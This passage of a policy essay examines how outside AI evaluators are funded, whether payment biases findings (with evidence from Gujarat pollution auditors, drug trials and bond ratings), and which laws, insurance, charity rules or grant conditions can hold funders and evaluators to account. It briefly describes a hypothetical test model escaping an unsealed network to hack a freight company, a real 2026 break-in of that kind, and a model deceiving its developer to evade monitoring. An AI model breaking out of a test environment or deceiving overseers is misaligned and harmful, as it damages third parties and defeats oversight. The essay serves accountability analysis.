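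METR's listed supporters include AISI and foundations such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. Its list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplies most of the money. Epoch AI publishes the amounts it receives but takes fees from developers. An evaluator could adopt both METR's rule on company money and Epoch AI's openness about amounts, but neither organisation has done so yet.

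The fees developers pay for-profit evaluators are the hardest to trace. Irregular, for example, does not publish its contracts, so a reader of a system card can't work out how much of Irregular's income comes from the developer whose model it tested. Irregular has also raised $80 million from investors, who will want it to keep the developers as customers.

Government funding can include developers' money. UK AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems follow human intentions, and it lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, alongside its Canadian counterpart and several foundations. The project has announced its first 60 grants, and a researcher who holds one may think of it as public money even though a developer helped pay for the programme. Because the grants fund research, they affect who develops testing methods more than they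 affect the verdict on any single model.

### Checking the commentators

Several commentators have written that one donor pays for most outside scrutiny of AI. The recipients' own records support part of this.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked money for AI safety research, or about $336 million since 2017. Later it gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for every cause since 2011, which can't be right if the true total is about $7 billion. The estimated share may still be roughly correct, since Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides a large share of the field's funding, but each of the article's figures needs checking.

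The article also reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and presents this as a sign of how fragile such organisations are. The drop may instead reflect accounting, because American nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood could then show almost no revenue while spending money it already had. According to the article, Redwood kept paying its researchers, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The grant of $36.6 million followed in 2025. Redwood does depend heavily on a few large decisions by one donor, but the figures don't show that donors had lost interest.

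According to the newsletter, METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money. METR's donor list is consistent with this because it names no Coefficient Giving grant, but the list is incomplete. It ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without naming their donors. Commentators also mention about $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. The center also did theoretical research, so it is unclear how much of that money paid for evaluations.

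TNW accurately describes the Hugging Face investigation as partly the work of a Coefficient Giving grantee, Redwood, but its headline presents Redwood as the investigator. OpenAI's agreement was with METR, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt took part as a METR contractor. The grant to Redwood therefore didn't pay for the whole investigation, and may not have paid for Greenblatt's time on it.

### A budget that follows share prices

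Much more money may soon arrive, largely from the companies that evaluators examine. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) and Anthropic's founders and employees held or had promised about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away 10 per cent of this in a year, it would come to about $37 billion. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and a smaller part to evaluators.

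Nearly all of the $370 billion is in shares of two companies, so the estimate moves with their share prices. The table applies different payout rates to Ransohoff's total. Five per cent is the minimum for an American private foundation. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that even the wealthy have tended to give 1 to 1.5 per cent a year.

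| Value of the shares | 10% a year | 5% a year | 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated, $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Half, $185 billion | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Double, $740 billion | $74 billion | $37 billion | $11.1 billion |

Halving the valuations halves the giving, but a low payout rate would reduce it even more. Reich points out that donors can claim a tax deduction when they put money into a donor-advised fund, an account for later giving, and then leave it there with no deadline for giving it away. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that such funds pay out about 20 per cent a year on average. Reich answered that some donors let the money sit, which an average doesn't show.

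The valuations have already risen a great deal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at $130 billion in January. By July, Berger put the two groups of donors' combined money at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it the foundation's. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80 per cent of their wealth. That pledge was worth about $21 billion in January, based on Forbes' estimate of $3.7 billion each (Fortune, 2026). *Who Funds the Watchdogs* later put it at $37.8 billion.

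TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the need for checks grew. A struggling developer might well cut its own safety staff. Epoch AI, however, invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, and says that gains would give it more capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". It seems to expect the greatest need when AI is advancing fast and the shares are rising. Both could be right, since a boom produces more capable models and a crash puts pressure on the companies that have them.

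If evaluators received 1 per cent of the expected $37 billion, they would have $370 million a year, about five times what METR raised in six months. Even half of that would be far more than they have now. A crash would hurt most if evaluators had already hired staff and signed leases based on the higher figure.

A greater concern is that donors may lose money when an evaluator reports bad news. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year. The "AI resilience" part of its programme is headed by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who was still working for the company when the foundation announced his move, according to Fortune (2026). If a damaging report about OpenAI lowered its share price by 1 per cent, a foundation with $130 billion in OpenAI shares would lose $1.3 billion, which is more than the minimum the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend this year. This could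 matter even if the foundation never interfered with a report, because it could choose to fund evaluators that study other subjects.

METR's rule against company money doesn't cover investors, so an evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on people who grew richer from investing in that developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also took part. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR and Epoch AI list both organisations as supporters. Some of these investors may since have sold their shares or given them away, and METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports despite these ties.

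### Berger's defence

Berger told Smith that outside checks such as Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He thinks governments move too slowly for this work and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also says state institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so donors can train people whom regulators may later hire. AISI's success in recruiting weakens this last argument for Britain, but the argument fits the American center much better, since that center has lost directors and has a small budget.

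He also sees a role for donors where the ethical argument for the work is strong but it has neither majority support among voters nor paying customers. His examples include vaccines for poor people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. Tests for rare disasters fit this description fairly well, because voters seldom reward a government for a disaster that doesn't happen.

Reich accepts that philanthropy can pay for long experiments that politicians and companies won't. He objects when donors treat their gifts as private self-expression, because a large gift can change public institutions. He thinks a donor should test an idea and then ask a legislature to adopt it. Outside evaluation of AI has partly followed this course, because AISI now does the kind of research that Redwood began.

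Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". Tuna said in a conversation on the website of Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and herself. More donors would make it less dependent on one couple, but if many of the new donors hold Anthropic shares, it would also have a larger stake in one developer. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's advice.

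His argument gives a reason for someone other than the state to pay for this work now, but it doesn't address whether donors influence what their grantees find. Asterisk, which published his debate with Reich, itself receives money from Coefficient Giving. It discloses this and says it keeps full control over what it prints.

### When pollution auditors stopped working for the polluters

The best evidence that payment changes findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for honesty could lose business.

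Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new rules. For those factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

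Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how widely factories differed.

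Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new rules almost certainly caused the change. But the rules changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the fee, the random assignment of auditors, or the threat of a repeat measurement. A foundation that pays an AI evaluator but lets the developer choose the evaluator would copy only part of what worked.

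Gujarat's auditors could also cheat unusually easily, by writing down a number just below the limit. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results. They depend more on their reputations than the auditors did, and many of their conclusions are judgements with no agreed limit to stay under. If payment affects their work, it probably does so through which questions they choose and how much effort they make, which a repeat measurement would catch less easily.

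### Drug trials and bond ratings

Medical research offers a closer comparison for that kind of influence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that a treatment worked (plausible range 19 to 37 per cent) and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (19 to 51 per cent).

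The sponsored studies were not visibly worse by the usual standards of quality, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors which treatment each patient received. A company can still tilt the result of a careful trial, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. It may also leave a disappointing trial unpublished. However, companies may prefer to pay for trials of treatments that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference in results without any bias.

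An AI evaluator could bias a test for dangerous abilities without reporting anything false. A model often fails a task until someone finds the right prompt or gives it better tools. An evaluator that stops trying early will tend to make the model look safer, even if every step it describes is sound. Readers need to know how many hours and how much computing power the evaluator used before it stopped. In a medical trial, by contrast, a lack of effort doesn't reliably favour the sponsor.

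Credit rating also resembles AI evaluation in that a few well-known firms do most of the work. Until the 1970s, investors paid the main American agencies for ratings of how safe bonds were. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch.

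When only Moody's charged bond issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where S&P could expect a larger fee or where the quality was lower, where an agency would have the most reason to please the client. This was one change at one company, and S&P might have altered its methods for other reasons at the same time. But the comparison with Moody's ratings of the same bonds rules out that the bonds had simply become safer.

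S&P's good reputation evidently didn't protect it from this pressure. Its case suggests that AI evaluations need the most scrutiny when the developer is a large client and the model is close to a danger threshold. Closeness to the threshold matters because leniency would make little difference to the evaluation of a plainly harmless model.

### Looking for a direct test on AI evaluators

No published study appears to have tested whether payment changes an AI evaluator's results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* links evaluators to their funders, but those links don't show what the evaluators would have found with different funding. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders cover when they evaluate matters such as bias, privacy and labour practices. A difference in coverage could come from expertise or access as easily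 as from payment.

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, is the most instructive single case. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the benchmark and owns them. OpenAI could see the questions and answers, except for 50 that Epoch AI kept back. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. It did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI advertised a new model, o3, with a score of over 25 per cent on the benchmark.

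Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 the following April and got about 10 per cent, much lower than the figure OpenAI had published. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of questions. Epoch AI published the lower figure even though OpenAI had paid it, but it had just faced public criticism over the undisclosed funding and may have been especially keen to show its independence.

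SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, is another example. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Critics can cite the ranking as evidence of bias and defenders can cite the lower score in reply, but neither fact shows what score a rater with different funders would have given.

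Funders may influence the field more by choosing which projects to support than by changing their results. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety group that closed after Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The rejection gives him a reason to blame the funder, but if he is right, researchers will avoid questions they don't expect Coefficient Giving to like, and people comparing finished evaluations won't notice the ones that were never done.

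Donors who fear AI could also bias findings towards danger. Coefficient Giving has argued for years that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and a grantee that finds an alarming ability may win its next grant more easily than one that finds nothing. The medical evidence covers companies that want good news, so it is of little use for judging donors who expect bad news. METR has published at least one result that doesn't fit such a bias. In a 2025 trial, it found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, which made the technology look less powerful than many people had assumed.

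Researchers could test for both kinds of bias by giving the same model to several evaluators and deciding at random whether the developer or an unconnected donor pays each one. A separate team would then repeat a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat. Researchers would need dozens of such comparisons to separate the effect of payment from ordinary differences between evaluators, and the field has only a handful of qualified evaluators. They could more cheaply check whether, among the 166 or so outside evaluations in the system cards, the ones that developers paid for reached milder conclusions about similar models, though the developers would have chosen which evaluations went into the cards.

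## Who can hold private funders and evaluators to account?

Suppose a Californian foundation gives a nonprofit $2 million to test how well a developer's unreleased model can hack. The developer supplies the model with its safeguards turned off. The nonprofit leaves an internet connection open by mistake, as Irregular did in 2026, and the model breaks into a freight company in Illinois and deletes its bookings. Nobody is hurt, but the company loses $3 million.

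Several authorities could take an interest afterwards. Hardly any of them could have stopped the test, and few have any power over the foundation.

| Mechanism | Who can inspect | Who can stop the test | Who can punish | Does it reach the foundation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State audit laws | An auditor the developer hires; officials see less | Nobody | Illinois can fine the developer; California can strike off an auditor | No |
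| Voluntary standards | Whoever the parties let in | Nobody | Nobody, though a bad reputation costs work | No |
| Lawsuits and contracts | The victim's lawyers, once it sues | The developer, by withdrawing the model | A court, by awarding damages | Seldom, unless it directed the test |
| Insurance | The insurer | Nobody, but an insurer can refuse cover | The insurer, by raising the price | Only if it needs cover itself |
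| Charity law | Tax officials and attorneys general | An attorney general, through a court | Both | Yes |
| Grant conditions | The foundation | The foundation, by withholding money | The foundation | Only its own board checks it |
| Review boards | The board | The board, if the parties agreed to obey it | Usually nobody | Only if it agrees to a review |

### Laws on auditing developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California enacted two laws about auditors in September, but neither requires developers to hire one.

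| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | The largest developers must hire an auditor every year | Auditors must register before checking controls that state law requires | Evaluators may apply to become "independent verification organizations" |
| Who may do the work | Anyone competent who has worked with experts on the safety of advanced models | Registered people, partnerships and corporations | Auditors that meet the state's criteria, including nonprofits and universities |
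| Fees | Allowed, unless they depend on the result | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, unless they depend on the result |
| Penalties | Fines for developers, none for auditors | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the title |
| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the Act's reporting duties. The developer largely decides what to promise in its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could easily pass its audit.

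The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published in redacted form. It may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. METR had to negotiate for terms like these at OpenAI and Anthropic.

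The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that developers must also give the audit report to the state, but under the Act the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

### How the statutes test independence

The Illinois Act forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that had accepted $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI, as METR did, could audit OpenAI. The ban also doesn't mention the auditor's donors, so a nonprofit could apparently audit Anthropic while depending on donations from an Anthropic shareholder.

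California's AB 1405 has a broader test. It excludes auditors with any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A large donor's shares might count as such a relationship, though the Act doesn't mention donors either. Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

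The Act is less strict about jobs after the audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts, which would have barred auditors from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired can write a favourable report and apply once the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing independence rules instead, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against accountants. This suits the large accounting firms, which already have staff to handle such rules, while a nonprofit of machine-learning researchers has to set up its own procedures.

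SB 813 is the only one of the three laws that explicitly mentions an evaluator's funding sources. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause requiring each designated organisation to report annually any change in its funding that bears on its independence. Officials can ask about the funder after reading such a report, but the law gives them no power over the funder.

### What the laws would do about the freight company

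Even if all these laws had been in force, they would have done little about the break-in. AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. The nonprofit was measuring hacking ability, so it could have run the test without registering.

SB 813 fits better, because the state must consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a designated organisation. But the scheme is voluntary, as the office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, emphasises. The state cannot suspend the nonprofit's designation if it never applied for one, and even if it was designated, it could continue testing after losing the title.

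Illinois could act only against the developer, and only if the developer had broken the Act, for example by promising in its framework to keep outside tests offline and never checking that they were. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the Act covers. The money would go into a state fund. The freight company can't sue under the Act, though it keeps any right to sue under other laws.

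The developer might not even have to report the break-in. The Illinois General Assembly defined a "critical safety incident" mainly as one that kills or injures someone, or as harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this greatly increases the catastrophic risk. A $3 million loss caused by a model that followed its instructions on the wrong network meets none of these conditions.

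Lending a model to an evaluator also doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer could hand over the unreleased model without first publishing a report on it. This exemption is sensible, because outsiders should be able to test a model before release, but it means the state may not know about the test.

### New York, Congress and Europe

New York also planned to require audits, but negotiators dropped the requirement from the state's RAISE Act after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither it nor California's main law on advanced models requires audits.

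The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further than the states. The federal government would license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire to audit them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). An evaluator could lose its permission to do this work, not just a title. Two legislators from different parties have published the draft for discussion. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar scheme would work there.

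The European Union already has stronger powers over developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

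A Code of Practice accompanies the Act, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception matters because there are currently so few evaluators. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025.

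The Act's duties for these models fall on developers, so neither the nonprofit nor the foundation would have to answer to the Commission. The Act also largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market. So if the freight company were in Rotterdam, the AI Act might not apply to the test at all.

### Standards that nobody has to follow

Evaluators and governments have also written voluntary standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of private evaluators, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Nobody can fine an evaluator for ignoring it, but readers who know that an evaluation met AEF-1 have some assurance that the developer didn't control the result.

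Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit can be trusted. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, auditors check the developer continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. METR's six days at OpenAI would rank near the bottom. The scale would help readers compare audits of developers, but it doesn't show whether an auditor keeps its own test network sealed.

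Ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group, which used to call itself a network of AI safety institutes, gives guidance to private evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that this guidance is about automated tests, in which a program, often another language model, marks the answers, so it is useful for a set of chemistry questions but much less so for a laboratory trial with human beginners.

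The Canadian AI Safety Institute belongs to the network, and its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. UK AISI's summary adds an exception for details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons. If the nonprofit had published its network design before the test, another engineer might have spotted the open connection. Evaluators normally publish their methods along with their results, which is too late to prevent any harm from the test.

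Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord does not cover evaluators or foundations. It is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that dismissed its auditor would mainly face embarrassment.

Voluntary standards may still gain legal force indirectly, so the people who write them today could be deciding what the law will require in 2029. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. A judge deciding whether the nonprofit was careless would probably also look at what other evaluators do.

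Developers are among those who can hold private funders and evaluators to account. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when that is. If auditors adopt the report as best practice, they will judge developers partly by a standard the developers wrote.

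### Lawsuits and contracts

The freight company could sue the nonprofit for negligence. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, so the company's lawyers could see the test logs, the network settings and the emails about the deadline. Neither the audit laws nor the voluntary standards would let the company see these records. A judge could also order the nonprofit to stop a test, but only if someone learned of the test early enough to request the order.

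Winning wouldn't guarantee full payment. Suppose the nonprofit has $400,000 in savings and an insurance policy that pays $1 million. The company could recover at most $1.4 million of its $3 million from the nonprofit, which would then be bankrupt. The foundation might have billions, but it only made a grant, so the developer is the better defendant.

The developer's contract may also require the nonprofit to cover any claim against the developer, which puts the risk on the party least able to bear it. A nonprofit that needs access to the model may have to accept this term. A foundation could refuse to fund work under such a contract, or insist that the developer cover losses above the nonprofit's insurance limit.

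Legislators have disagreed about whether an outside check should protect a developer in court. In an early draft of SB 813, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft would only have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. Under the final law, having been audited is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, as CalMatters reports. The early draft would have made a favourable audit extremely valuable to developers, giving them more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

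Victims can use audits too. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and recommends that, before an audit, they consider legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if developers route the most critical findings through their lawyers, victims such as the freight company may never see them.

### Insurance

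An insurer is one of the few outside parties with a reason to inspect a test before it happens. Before covering the nonprofit, it might ask who controls the network and whether anyone watches the model while it works. If the answers were poor, it could refuse coverage or charge more. But this protects outsiders only if somebody requires the nonprofit to have insurance, and the three state laws don't.

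Insurance may also be hard to find. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that uses one could refuse to pay for the freight company's losses, even if the nonprofit thought it was covered. Insurers also have few past accidents to base prices on, and a single faulty test can affect many companies at once.

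Drug trials offer a stricter approach. European law requires every trial to have a sponsor, a person or organisation responsible for starting and managing the trial and arranging its financing. Countries must also make sure that injured patients can get compensation, through insurance or something similar. Nobody has to take on the sponsor's role in a test of an AI model. In the example, the foundation arranged the money, the nonprofit managed the test and the developer may have suggested it, so each can say that the other two are responsible.

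If the sponsor rule were applied to AI tests, it would cover a foundation that starts and organises a test, but not one that only funds it. The rule would also have to protect outsiders, because the freight company, unlike a patient, never agreed to take part.

### What charity law can reach

Charity law gives officials direct power over foundations. An American private foundation must file a public yearly tax return that lists the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant. The freight company could find the $2 million grant there, perhaps many months later and with a description as vague as "AI security research".

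The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, requires a foundation to look into a for-profit evaluator such as Irregular before giving it a grant, and to get a written commitment on how the company will use the money. The foundation must then collect reports and pass details on to the IRS. A foundation that does not meet these requirements owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, and a manager who knowingly approved the grant may owe tax personally. A grant to an ordinary public charity usually involves none of these duties, even if the charity plans to run the same test.

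The IRS checks that tax-free money goes to charitable purposes, but a dangerous test can have a charitable purpose. In the example, the foundation wanted to protect the public and the nonprofit spent the money as promised, so tax officials would probably find nothing wrong.

State attorneys general have wider powers. They can demand a charity's records, sue directors who neglected their duties and ask a court to remove them. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to get safety commitments from OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, before it restructured. But OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure, and its plans had been in the news for months. Attorneys general have few staff to watch ordinary grants and mostly pursue fraud. To act against this foundation's directors, an attorney general would have to show that they had been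 seriously careless, for instance by ignoring a warning about the nonprofit's network.

Britain's Charity Commission can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's bank accounts and suspend its trustees. It expects charities to report serious incidents promptly, including significant harm to people affected by their work. A British nonprofit would probably have to tell the Commission about the freight company. The Commission could ask whether the trustees had managed the risk properly, though it has no particular expertise in AI.

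Donors can avoid much of this supervision by choosing how they give. A billionaire who pays an evaluator out of personal wealth or through an ordinary company files no public list of grants. A donor-advised fund lists its grants, but not which donor suggested each one. Public charities can leave their donors' names out of the public version of their tax returns.

### Grant conditions

The foundation could have done more than any of these officials to prevent the accident. It could have paid $500,000 at the start and held back the remaining $1.5 million until an independent engineer confirmed that the test network was sealed. It could also have required insurance, a named person with authority to halt the test, and immediate notice to anyone the model harmed.

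These conditions work best before the grant has been spent. After the accident, the foundation could cancel future payments and demand back any money the nonprofit hadn't spent. Recovering money already spent on salaries is much harder, and suing a grantee that faces a $3 million claim would achieve little. The freight company normally couldn't enforce the conditions, because it wasn't a party to the agreement. A foundation that wants to protect third parties can give them a right to claim under the agreement.

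A foundation may hesitate to set strict conditions, because directing the work increases its legal risk. It can limit that risk by setting safety conditions and letting the evaluator choose its questions and methods and draw its own conclusions. For example, requiring the evaluator to seal the network does not restrict what it may conclude about the model.

Only the foundation's own board can check whether its staff enforce such conditions. A family foundation's board may consist of the donor and a few relatives or advisers, none of whom can assess a network diagram. The board could appoint an outside expert to report to it directly, but few laws would require this.

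### Review before a test and reports after it

Medical researchers are used to asking a committee for permission before they start. At American universities, this committee is an institutional review board, which can reject or stop a study that puts its participants at too much risk. A board would have reviewed a trial like the one in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with AI help. The hacking test would probably have been outside its remit because it had no human participants.

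Under federal rules, these boards are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board might therefore protect the beginners from spills without considering whether the published results could help someone make a weapon. Biosafety committees do consider the danger to people outside the laboratory, but they review work with organisms, not software.

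Stanford University has tried a different kind of board for an AI grants programme. Researchers had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them, and the university released the money only after a panel had discussed the plan with them. A foundation could copy this without a new law. For the hacking test, its panel would need at least one reviewer who could read the network settings and another to consider the interests of companies like the freight firm.

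A panel that the foundation appoints and pays may not want to block the foundation's favourite project. Several foundations could share a panel and agree in advance to follow its decisions, which would also reduce the danger of one overconfident funder going ahead alone. A panel that met monthly would be too slow for tests that Irregular has to finish within days. The panel could save time by approving a laboratory and its standard precautions once, then reviewing only the tests that depart from them.

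Reporting rules have a similar gap. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The nonprofit has no such duty, although it would usually discover the accident first. An employee of the nonprofit could report it, because the state accepts reports from the public, but the Act's whistleblower protection covers developers' employees, not the nonprofit's.

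California protects a registered auditor's staff if they report violations of AB 1405 to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that runs the register. An engineer who reported the open connection might not be protected, because the test wasn't an audit under that law and the nonprofit may not have registered.

### Where nobody has authority

Before the accident, only the nonprofit, the developer and the foundation could have stopped the hacking test, and all three wanted it to go ahead. Unlike in a bank test, which involves a regulator, no public official had to approve it or had a right to hear about it.

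The example is also more favourable to the victim than many real cases would be. If the nonprofit had used a model that anyone can download, there would be no developer to withdraw it or to pay for the damage. An individual donor, unlike a foundation, wouldn't have to tell anyone about the money. And if the model had copied data instead of deleting bookings, the freight company might never have noticed.

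After the accident, the nonprofit might have no general duty to tell the freight company what happened. If the model had taken customers' personal data, privacy law would probably require the freight company to tell those customers, but it can do so only if it finds out. The companies involved in the real break-ins of 2026 mostly informed their victims, but they did so voluntarily.

State law could fill part of this gap by requiring evaluators to give a public body short notice of tests with safeguards off and to tell victims promptly. Neither duty would give the state control over the findings. Notice would help little unless the official who received it understood the test and had the power to delay it. An agency with only a few staff might file the notices without reviewing them.

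### Would heavier rules drive out small evaluators?

Registration, insurance, review panels and the ten years of record-keeping that AB1405 requires cost money. If they cost an evaluator $150,000 a year, they would take 15 per cent of a $1 million budget but half a per cent of a $30 million one. The small evaluator might close or sell itself to a large consultancy. Developers would then have fewer critics, and those that remained might be the firms that depend most on developers' fees.

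Small evaluators also have little spare money for new costs. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising suggests that the best-known evaluators are doing well, but a university group or a new nonprofit can't count on the same support. Illinois creates another obstacle by requiring auditors to have already employed or contracted with people who understand the safety of advanced models.

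After Congress tightened the rules for auditors of listed companies in 2002, more than 600 small audit firms left that market. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, who counted them, found that these firms had tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed, and that their former clients got better audits afterwards. This supports the case for strict rules, but companies still had many auditors to choose from. AI has so few capable evaluators that losing three or four could leave nobody to test for some dangers.

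Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The fund could also cover small evaluators' insurance and registration. It would stop any one developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with fees, but an association of developers would still have some influence over the money. A fund run by a public body or an independent board would be safer.

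Legislators can also limit the burden by matching the rules to the danger of the test, regardless of the evaluator's size. Two researchers who check whether a chatbot gives bad tax advice can't do much harm, and requiring them to buy insurance might only stop them from working. If the same two people run a hacking agent with its safeguards off, they can damage a stranger's business as badly as a large firm could. An evaluator that can't afford to seal its network, or to compensate the people it harms, shouldn't run that kind of test.

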